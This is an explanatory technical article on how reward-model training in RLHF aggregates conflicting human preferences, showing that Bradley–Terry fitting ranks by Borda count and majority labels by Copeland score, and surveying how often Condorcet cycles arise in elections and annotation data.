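# Schulze-style ranked aggregation for reward models: what it can reconcile in conflicting human preferences, and what Arrow-type theorems still rule out

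## From conflicting judgments to a single reward: the problem and its vocabulary

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers collect many such judgments, use them to fit a function that scores answers, and then train the model to give answers that score highly. This procedure uses a single scale of better and worse, but the people who supply the judgments don't share one, because they disagree about length, tone, religion and risk. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting individual preferences like these into collective decisions. One of its tools is the Schulze method, a voting rule that produces a ranking even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

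### How RLHF works

Most later work builds on a recipe from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The annotators first wrote good answers to prompts (the requests a user types), and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 of them.

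The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each prompt x and response y one number. In practice developers take a language model, remove its last layer, and fit a new one that outputs a score instead of a word. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

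P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal rewards mean a fifty-fifty choice. A gap of 1 means that about 73 per cent prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps between rewards affect these probabilities, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose it so that the contractors' own written answers had an average reward of 0.

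The last step needs no annotators. The language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, because a policy optimised too strongly for the score exploits the reward model's mistakes. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) minus a multiple of the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

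RLHF is now only one part of a model's training after pretraining on web text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI judgments have also replaced some human ones, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset. Some teams collect no judgments of their own. The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes every score from an existing public reward model. A team that does this also adopts, probably without examining it, the way that the reward model's makers handled conflicts in their data.

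### Why one number per response implies an order

Every reward model scores each response to a prompt with a real number, so if r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C), then r(A) > r(C). Its ranking of the responses is therefore transitive, regardless of the model's size or training, though it may contain ties.

This is a mild demand for one person. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper in the field, assumes a single overseer who compares short stretches of an agent's behaviour. It describes preferences as "generated by" a reward function when the overseer's choices follow the reward. People sometimes contradict themselves, but someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. If 40 contractors or several thousand strangers replace the overseer, the assumption that one reward function lies behind all their choices needs a defence.

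### Noise around a shared truth, or a conflict of values

The usual defence is that annotators share one standard but sometimes misapply it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that RLHF methods assume a "ground-truth" reward function that people's choices reflect with some noise. If that is right, annotators are interchangeable, their errors cancel, and more data brings the estimate closer to the true reward.

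Some disagreement is error about a shared truth. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for inattention, unclear guidelines and plain error, which a better-designed task can reduce. But doubts about whether there is a shared truth date from the start of RLHF on language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between annotators who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. It attributed this to the questions having no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two outputs are similar. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the remaining disagreement came from carelessness or from sincere differences in judgment.

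*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a user writes to a chatbot about struggling with a loss. One group of users wants a reply that affirms their faith, and another wants a secular one. Neither group is mistaken, so collecting more comparisons would only measure their disagreement more precisely. The researchers also surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and, for each, picked one of four responses, two of which represented opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional versus secular. Most people were near the middle, but every country had substantial groups towards each extreme. The researchers chose the responses to bring out differences, so the survey shows that such conflicts exist but provides little evidence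 of how often they occur in ordinary training data.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreement in ordinary data. The researchers took two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses, and recovered the individual judgments that the published versions had merged. Excluding cases where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39 per cent of the pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find out why annotators disagreed. More than three quarters involved factors such as length, technical depth or a prompt open to more than one reading. Outright errors in a response played a part in 14 per cent of the sample from one dataset and 24 per cent of the sample from the other.

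The classification is a matter of judgment, and the three team members who cross-checked it agreed only moderately. Much of the disagreement the team found among annotators is also about taste rather than moral outlook, and some of it would vanish if users wrote clearer prompts. Still, preferring short answers to long ones is not an annotation error. The reward models that the team tested did not reflect these differences in preference. Their outputs favoured one response about as strongly where annotators had split as where they had agreed.

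A third possibility is that the annotator had no preference and chose an answer only because the task required one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences, through weak, context-dependent ones, to answers that reflect no preference, and that the field lacks tools to tell where a given annotation falls. No method of combining judgments can fix this problem, and the discussion of merging preferences that follows assumes that annotators have them.

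How to interpret a tally of preferences depends on whether the disagreement is treated as noise or as conflict. Suppose that 60 per cent of a large pool of annotators prefer response A to response B. If they are all estimating one quality, A is almost certainly better, and the other 40 per cent were wrong. If they want different things, a developer who trains the model towards A sides with the majority and gives the other 40 per cent an answer they like less. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, conclude that where annotators inherently disagree, fitting a reward is a way of aggregating preferences, not just statistical estimation. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the aggregation determines which of several valid readings reach the training process.

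### Annotators as voters, responses as candidates

The vocabulary of elections fits preference aggregation. Annotators are the voters, responses are the candidates, and comparisons are the ballots. A *profile* is the full list of every annotator's preferences over the responses, and a voting rule is the method that turns profiles into results. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes rules that return a complete collective ranking (social welfare functions) from rules that return only a winner (social choice functions). Reward modelling belongs with the rules that return a ranking, since reinforcement learning needs a score for mediocre responses as well as for the best one.

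Candidates can be defined in several ways. Conitzer and colleagues consider options including all possible settings of a network's parameters (which nobody could compare), the few responses shown to an annotator, and probability distributions over responses. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *MAPPING SOCIAL CHOICE THEORY TO RLHF*, prefer pairs of a prompt and a response, because a reward model must be able to score any such pair. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The simplest approach, which Halpern and colleagues also take in much of their analysis, is to fix one prompt and treat its responses as the candidates.

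The likeness to an election has limits that matter for any proposal to use a real voting rule. A textbook voter ranks every candidate, whereas an annotator judges only a tiny and often arbitrary selection. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare three public datasets, including HH and PRISM, which both have one annotator per prompt. In HH, an early collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, 115 people supplied about 169,000 comparisons. PRISM drew on 1,500 people, whose median contribution was 19 comparisons. When only one person has judged a prompt, there is no majority for that prompt, and any aggregation happens inside the reward model, across prompts.

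Their own dataset, Community Alignment, goes further, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator and 2,582 prompts that have at least ten annotators each. Each ballot still gives only a partial ranking, because annotators picked the best of four responses. That settles three of the six pairs and leaves the order of the other three responses unknown.

Elections also have a fixed list of candidates, whereas the possible responses to a prompt are practically unlimited. Annotators see only the responses a language model produced, and a voting rule cannot promote one they were never shown. That selection can be very narrow. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four responses at a time from each of 21 models, in 60 to 80 per cent of cases none of the four expressed traditional values or, on the study's other dimension, values of economic and physical security.

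The reward must also apply beyond the comparisons annotators made. Dai and Fleisig compare the task to an election whose outcome must measure the merit of candidates who have not yet stood. Halpern and colleagues say a reward model must generalise to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. They add that people interact with the policy, not the reward model, so a reward with every desirable property may still produce a policy that lacks them.

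### Nine annotators and a circle

Set all those complications aside for a moment. Take one prompt, three responses A, B and C, and nine annotators who each rank all three without error:

- 4 annotators rank A > B > C
- 3 annotators rank B > C > A
- 2 annotators rank C > A > B

The groups of 4 and 2 annotators prefer A to B, a majority of 6 to 3. The groups of 4 and 3 prefer B to C, a majority of 7 to 2. The groups of 3 and 2 prefer C to A, a majority of 5 to 4. The *majority margin* of one response over another is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second.

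| Comparison | For | Against | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| B over C | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| C over A | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, the preferences form a *Condorcet cycle*. A reward model that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because r(A) cannot exceed itself. Equivalently, the gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

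Each of the nine annotators has a transitive ranking, and a reward model fitted to that annotator alone could represent it exactly, for example with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The cycle appears only when we count majorities across annotators. Nine million annotators with the same rankings in the same proportions would also produce it, so a shortage of data is not the cause.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the exact tallies either. It makes the odds of one response over another equal to e raised to the gap in reward, so the odds around any cycle must multiply to 1. Here they multiply to 6/3 × 7/2 × 5/4 = 8.75. Training would still return three rewards, and hence an order, so it would act as a voting rule that nobody had chosen. The choice of rule can change the winner, as Conitzer and colleagues show with a cycle among 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known voting rules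 produce three different winners.

A *Condorcet winner* is a response that beats every other response in head-to-head majority votes. The nine annotators have none, since every response loses to another. But if just one of the three who rank B > C > A switched to B > A > C, A would become the Condorcet winner, beating C by 5 to 4 and still beating B by 6 to 3.

A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Such a rule must rank A first on the altered profile. The original profile has no Condorcet winner, so Condorcet-consistent rules can differ on it.

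Dai and Fleisig adapt this idea to reward models by asking whether a response beats its rivals in average utility across the population, rather than by majority vote. If eight annotators slightly prefer X and a ninth strongly prefers Y, the majority favours X, but Y may have the higher average utility. Here, "Condorcet-consistent" keeps its older sense, which depends only on majorities.

Majority comparisons can rule out some responses even when there is no Condorcet winner. The *Smith set* is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. For the nine annotators, it contains all three responses. If we add a fourth response, D, that everybody ranks last, D loses every contest by 9 to 0 and the Smith set is still A, B and C. The cycle leaves the order of those three unsettled, but majorities place all of them above D. When a Condorcet winner exists,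 the Smith set contains only that response.

To what extent can a rule such as Schulze's turn majorities like these, including circular ones, into an order that a reward model can learn? And which combinations of reasonable demands on that order can no rule satisfy? Kenneth Arrow proved the first such result, for one short list of demands, in 1951.

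## The voting rule hidden in ordinary reward fitting

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) identifies the voting rule that Bradley–Terry training applies, without anyone choosing it, as the Borda count. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this rule in the eighteenth century for elections with several candidates. The proof is short and assumes ideal conditions. It also shows what a developer would have to change to get a different rule.

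### From the loss to the Borda count

Fix one prompt and let each of its responses have its own reward, free to take any value. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) for the logistic function, so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts a share of σ(r(y) − r(z)). Training minimises a loss: the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If every pair receives the same number of comparisons, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

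L(r) = −Σ P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses.

The *Borda score* of a response y is how often annotators prefer it to a randomly drawn rival, calculated as the average of P(y, z) over all rivals z. According to the theorem, if finite rewards r* minimise the loss, then r*(y) > r*(z) exactly when y has a higher Borda score than z.

To prove it, start from the fact that at a minimum the slope of the loss in each reward is zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the contest between y and z contributes σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z) to the slope in r(y). Adding these contributions over all of y's rivals and setting the total to zero gives

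Σ P(y, z) = Σ σ(r*(y) − r*(z)).

The left side is y's Borda score times the number of its rivals, and the right side is the fitted model's prediction of that total. So the fit matches each response's overall support, though it may get the support in any single contest wrong.

We add one half to both sides. This is σ(0), the score y would get against itself, so the right side becomes f(r*(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r*(z)) sums over all responses z, including y. The function f is the same for every response and strictly increasing, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

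Ernst Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to rate chess players, as *Systemic Testing on Bradley-Terry Model against Nonlinear Ranking Hierarchy* recounts, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Halpern and colleagues trace the balance between actual and predicted totals back to Zermelo's paper. Zermelo and several successors assumed that the model had generated the results. Halpern and colleagues credit the theorem in nearly its present form to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009).

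The Borda count can disagree with Condorcet only when the annotators' votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the votes fit the model, the response with the highest reward would also beat every rival by majority.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result into RLHF. It studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. Its version of the theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly drawn pairs, and a randomly drawn annotator for each comparison.

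If the responses fall into two groups and every comparison between the groups favours the same one, moving the groups' rewards further apart always lowers the loss, so no finite rewards minimise it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, which guarantees a minimum. The order is still Borda's for any positive λ, because the penalty only adds another increasing term to f.

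A simulation by the same researchers shows how far the resulting order can be from a ranking by average utility. They numbered alternatives from 0 to 1. An alternative a below 0.8 had utility a for everyone, and one from 0.8 upwards had utility 2a for half the population and 0 for the other half. Average utility therefore equals a for every alternative, which puts the divisive ones at the top. Borda scores put them in the middle, because alternative 0.9 wins half its comparisons, the same as alternative 0.4. The researchers' fitted utilities closely followed the Borda scores.

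They then trained reward models on HH, where annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The models' input didn't include which standard applied. The test prompts were "jailbreaks", written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 per cent of these prompts. The figure was 3.7 per cent for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1 per cent for one trained on all the data. Almost any way of blending the two standards would give a result between the two extremes, so this experiment shows that reward training aggregates them, but the simulation is better evidence that it does so by Borda count.

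### Five annotators and a beaten winner

The Borda count can rank a response first even though a majority prefers another response to it and to everything else. Five annotators are enough:

- 3 annotators rank A > B > C
- 2 annotators rank B > C > A

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner. With three candidates, elections that use the Borda count usually award two points for first place, one for second and none for third. This gives the same order as the Borda score, since a response's points on each ballot equal the number of rivals it beats. The rewards below come from minimising the loss numerically, with C's reward set to 0.

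| Response | Borda points | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×2 + 2×0 = 6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 3×1 + 2×2 = 7 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 3×0 + 2×1 = 2 | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 42 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and 78 per cent prefer A to C, when the true figure is 60 per cent for both. The two errors cancel, so A's total is correct, as the proof requires.

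An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) point out in *Differential Voting* that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair always gives the majority's choice the higher reward. The best gap in reward is log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive whenever P is above one half. That gap would be 0.41 for both A over B and A over C. But all five annotators prefer B to C, and the best gap for a unanimous pair is infinite. Three rewards cannot produce all three gaps at once, so minimizing the loss over all the pairs gives a compromise, which is the Borda order.

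Whether A or B gets the highest reward depends on how often C appears in comparisons, even though nobody ranks C first. The version of the theorem that Halpern and colleagues give allows some responses to appear more often than others, and the Borda score weights each rival by how often it appears. With this weighting, B has the highest reward only if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison. If the language model wrote C less often than that, A would have the highest reward, although no annotator's preferences had changed. Because Borda scores depend on the other responses in the pool, Borda satisfies only a weakened form of Arrow's independence condition, and near-duplicate responses can distort its results.

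Whether B is the wrong choice is debatable. B is first or second on every ballot, while two of the five annotators put A last. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, so it tends to pick a compromise and mark down polarising ones. The standard complaint is that this rewards blandness. A Condorcet winner can lose first place under Borda, but its score is always above the average of one half, because it wins more than half the votes against each rival.

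Small gaps in reward can still have large effects on the policy. Halpern and colleagues consider the ideal case in which policy training reaches its exact optimum. Each response's probability is then proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker Kullback–Leibler penalty. Suppose the starting model wrote A, B and C equally often. With the rewards above and β = 1, the trained policy would write B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent. With β = 5, it would write B 82 per cent of the time and A 18 per cent, even though most annotators prefer A to B.

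### One majority label per pair

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the Borda result to criticize standard RLHF. It argues that the method can fail to put the Condorcet winner first, even when most annotators rank that response first. In the five-annotator example, A is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of most annotators.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that this depends on which labels go into the loss. Suppose the developer trains on a single label per pair, naming the response that the majority prefers. P(y, z) is then 1 if a majority prefers y to z, and 0 if a majority prefers z. The proof above still applies, because it needs only that P(y, z) and P(z, y) add up to 1 and that every pair counts equally. So the same loss and training code now rank responses by their *Copeland score*, the number of rivals each one beats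 by majority.

A Condorcet winner beats all its rivals, and every other response loses at least once, so the Condorcet winner always has the highest Copeland score. Training on majority labels is therefore Condorcet-consistent. For the five annotators, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the order is A > B > C. Unanimity also holds when every annotator has a full ranking, because if all of them prefer y to z, then y beats z and everything that z beats.

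The proof by Xiao and colleagues has a gap. They set the slope of the loss to zero, which assumes finite rewards. But a Condorcet winner never loses a majority label, so raising its reward always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no finite minimum in exactly the cases the Condorcet guarantee covers. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use fixes this, because the ranking by score then holds for any positive λ.

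After the repair, the order of the rewards reflects the votes, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the penalty. If we sum the loss over the three pairs of the example and set λ to 0.1, A, B and C get rewards of about 1.76, 0 and −1.76. With λ at 0.01, the rewards are about 3.39, 0 and −3.39. An and colleagues run into the same difficulty with their own loss. They observe that weight decay (a standard method that pulls a network's parameters towards zero) or stopping training early can serve as such a penalty in practice.

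Their own loss is meant to produce Copeland-like behaviour without a prior vote. It levels off once the gap between two responses is large, so confident wins stop adding to the score. However, their consistency proof only shows that the gap has the right sign for a single pair considered in isolation. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss also meets this condition, yet it ranks responses by Borda count.

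Majority labels are already common. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent alignment projects reduce annotators' votes to a majority label before fitting and treat the split as noise. Xiao and colleagues add that every label is already a 0 or a 1 when only one annotator judges each pair, which they take to be the usual arrangement because a second judgment doubles the cost. In that case, standard training and Copeland training are the same procedure. The critics' theorem describes a fit to full vote shares, which many developers never use, so current practice is to that extent closer to Condorcet's idea than *Jackpot!* suggests.

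This defence depends on weighting all pairs equally. When some pairs receive more comparisons than others, the proof no longer holds, and Xiao and colleagues cite a counterexample by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia in which ordinary fitting contradicts a consistent set of majorities. Real reward models also share one set of parameters across all prompts and responses, which can break guarantees that hold when each response's reward can vary independently.

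### A majority of one

The larger difficulty is that when one person supplies each label, a majority in the dataset may not reflect a majority of the population from which the developer drew the annotators. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) restates Xiao and colleagues' result with its condition: RLHF is Condorcet-consistent if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Under that condition, a response that wins every comparison in the dataset will get the highest reward, even if most of that population prefers another.

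Xiao and colleagues base their model of practice on the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, in which one annotator ranks all the responses shown for a prompt. A ranking contains no cycles, so for that prompt the guarantee only means reproducing that annotator's order. The setting of Xiao and colleagues also allows different people to judge different pairs, and even allows one person's labels to form a cycle.

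Suppose a large population holds the five annotators' preferences in the same proportions, and a different randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs. A beats B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.6, while B always beats C. A therefore wins both its comparisons in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of samples. B wins both of its comparisons in 40 per cent, whenever the person judging A against B prefers B. In the remaining 24 per cent, the three labels form a cycle and the rewards tie. The theorem of Xiao and colleagues holds in every sample, yet B comes first more often than A, the population's Condorcet winner.

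When one random person judges each pair, the expected number of comparisons that y wins is the sum of P(y, z) over its rivals, which is the population's Borda score times the number of rivals. So y's Copeland score in the sample, which counts these wins, is a very noisy estimate of its Borda score in the population. If the developer collects more labels for each pair and fits the model to all of them, the noise shrinks and the fitted ranking approaches the Borda order, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. A reward model that generalises across thousands of similar prompts probably averages out some of the noise too, even if no pair in its data has two labels.

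Estimating the population's majority preference on each pair requires a panel to vote on that pair. If a separate panel of three randomly chosen people judges each pair in the example, A comes first 42 per cent of the time and B 35 per cent. With panels of eleven, A comes first 57 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. A handful of votes can't reliably detect a 60–40 split, so panels need about a hundred people for A to come first 96 per cent of the time.

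Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues note in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) that cost usually keeps groups of annotators small. They wanted to study how well a few people's feedback predicts a population's, but found that popular RLHF datasets had too few people and rating scales that were too coarse. They collected their own dataset, in which 39 people each answered all 1,020 questions about social attitudes.

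Xiao and colleagues call the Condorcet consistency of present practice "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels. A developer who starts buying several judgments per pair, perhaps to represent people better, and adds them all to the loss as separate comparisons moves from the Copeland rule to the Borda count. To keep Condorcet consistency, the developer would have to combine each pair's judgments by majority vote.

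### Back to the circle of nine

Neither rule gives much importance to the cycle in the nine annotators' majority preferences. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

| Response | Borda points | Reward fitted to all votes | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.45 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.45 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 1 |

A reward model fitted to all the votes gives A and B the same reward, although two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B. It also predicts that 61 per cent prefer A to C, but a majority prefers C. A reward model fitted to majority labels gives all three responses the same reward, so it provides no signal for favouring one over another in policy training.

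The two ties have different causes. As *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* explains, Borda points rank responses in the same order as the sum of their majority margins. A's margins are +3 against B and −1 against C, while B's are −3 against A and +5 against C. Both sums are +2 because B's large win over C makes up for its loss to A. Copeland scores ignore the size of the margins, so C's one-vote win over A counts as much as B's five-vote win over C.

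A finer rule would have to use the margins to choose between conflicting majorities, without adding them up so that a response's big wins over weak responses outweigh its loss to a Condorcet winner. In this circle, C's majority over A is the narrowest, and setting it aside would leave A > B > C. That is easy to do by eye with three responses, but with nine responses and several overlapping circles, the rule has to specify which majorities to set aside.

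## How often pooled human feedback runs in circles

A rule that decides which majorities to set aside is worth its complexity only if majorities conflict reasonably often. Estimates of how often they do range from under 1 per cent of elections to near certainty, mainly because researchers count different events and assume different numbers of people and options.

### Cycles, missing winners and misfitted odds

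A cycle can exist among the responses to a prompt without affecting which one comes first. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with four responses. Majorities of 51, 51 and 54 per cent form a cycle among the first three, but the fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent. A developer who wanted only the best response would never notice the cycle, but a reward model cannot avoid it because it has to order all four.

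A missing Condorcet winner is a more serious failure. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle, because every response loses to some other response, and moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it eventually leads back to one already visited. With three responses, the converse also holds, so a cycle means there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues also prove that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D do.

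A reward model may be unable to reproduce the exact vote shares even when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer A to C. The order A > B > C agrees with every majority. But the Bradley–Terry model multiplies odds along a chain, so odds of 1.5 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C imply odds of 2.25 for A over C, or 69 per cent. Therefore, no three rewards give 60 per cent for all three pairs.

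| Example | Cycle? | Condorcet winner? | Can Bradley–Terry rewards match the exact shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine annotators | Yes | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues' four responses | Yes | Yes | No |
| 60 per cent on every pair | No | Yes | No |

Only the first two examples need a rule for breaking cycles. In the third, any Condorcet-consistent rule puts A first, and the difficulty is the size of the gaps between rewards.

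### When a cycle is almost certain

The strongest claim that cycles are common comes from a theorem by Liu and colleagues. They take a fixed number of annotators, at least three, each with a strict ranking of n responses. In the simplest version, every annotator draws a ranking at random, with all possible rankings equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption impartial culture. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

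1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The number that grows is n, the number of responses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which is a mistake. With three responses under impartial culture, the chance of a cycle is 5.6 per cent for three annotators, and it never exceeds about 8.8 per cent however many more join.

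Adding responses makes a cycle much more likely. If n responses are split into separate groups of three, the groups are independent under impartial culture, and with three annotators each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. The chance that no group forms one is (17/18)^(n/3), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. The chance of a cycle somewhere among the responses is therefore at least about 44 per cent with 30 responses and 99.7 per cent with 300.

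The chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls to zero, but much more slowly. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Liu and colleagues find that it shrinks like 1/√n with three annotators, and at a rate approaching 1/n with large panels. Annotators usually see only a few responses per prompt, so ordinary data is not close to these limits. In simulations of impartial culture with 25 voters, there is no Condorcet winner 8.4 per cent of the time with three options, 16.6 per cent with four and 47.5 per cent with ten.

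Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one with a probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. If all the weights lie between two fixed limits, the exponential bound still holds, with constants that depend on the limits and the number of annotators.

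This extension supports a weaker conclusion than "impossibility" in the title suggests. Under the model, an annotator prefers y to z with probability λ(y) / (λ(y) + λ(z)), where λ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. A reward model could therefore match the whole population's preferences perfectly, and if the weights all differ, the population has no cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a fixed panel judges more and more responses, many of them almost equally good. These cycles are real if only the panel members' preferences count, but they are sampling error if the panel is a sample of a larger public. Liu and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to prefer methods such as Nash learning, which works directly from pairwise preferences, but for this model of annotators a larger panel would also help.

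### What elections show

Real elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found one in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections. Of these 1,936 elections, 16 (0.8 per cent) had none. This count leaves out cycles among losing candidates, so the share of elections with any cycle could be higher.

Both American exceptions were close. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In a 2021 council race in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, the narrowest margin in the circle was 15 votes.

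Small online polls are a better match for annotation panels, and they give different results. Todd and Volić looked at 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked voting, and found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6 per cent. The polls that had one averaged nine options and 33 ballots. Some of the others may have had ties instead of cycles, since ties are common when few people vote. Andrew Myers, who runs the site, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls and found cycles in 17 per cent of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1 per cent of those with at least 100, and 1.2 per cent of those with at least 300.

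How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports one in 86 per cent of its elections, but in only 37 per cent of those that rank cities. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings, some city lost to no other but tied with at least one. Political elections may therefore be a poor guide to how people judge chatbot answers, which differ in many ways at once.

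### Why real preferences cycle less than random ones

Under the impartial culture model, every pair of responses is truly tied, so chance alone decides which one wins the majority. Real annotators agree with each other far more than this, and we can calculate how much their agreement limits cycles.

An annotator with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a circle, so the three vote shares add up to at most 200 per cent, an average of two thirds. The nine annotators' shares of 6/9, 7/9 and 5/9 add up to exactly that limit. If 80 per cent of annotators prefer A to B and 80 per cent prefer B to C, at most 40 per cent can prefer C to A, so there is no circle. A circle is also impossible whenever two majorities along a chain add up to 150 per cent or more.

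Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. If every pair of responses were equally contentious, that rate would correspond to majorities of about 84 per cent, which are too large for three responses to form a cycle. But some pairs are much closer than others, so cycles could still occur among the most contested responses.

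The chance of a cycle also depends on how annotators disagree. If responses differ only in length, and everyone prefers those closer to their own ideal length, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, even if annotators disagree strongly. Cycles can arise more easily on prompts where people weigh several qualities differently, such as tone, detail and religious outlook.

### What a finer reward model can see

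Whether a cycle affects a reward model also depends on which responses the model can distinguish. A typical reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from the embedding alone, so two responses with the same embedding get the same reward.

Dong, Yu and Poupart, in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure a reward model's excess loss. This is its training loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every true vote share. Let p be the true share for a pair, q the average share over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from it, and σ(Δr) the share that the rewards predict. Then

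excess loss = average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ σ(Δr)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call the first term the embedding loss, which is the cost of treating different responses as the same. The second is the agreement cost, which is the cost of forcing the remaining shares into a single set of rewards.

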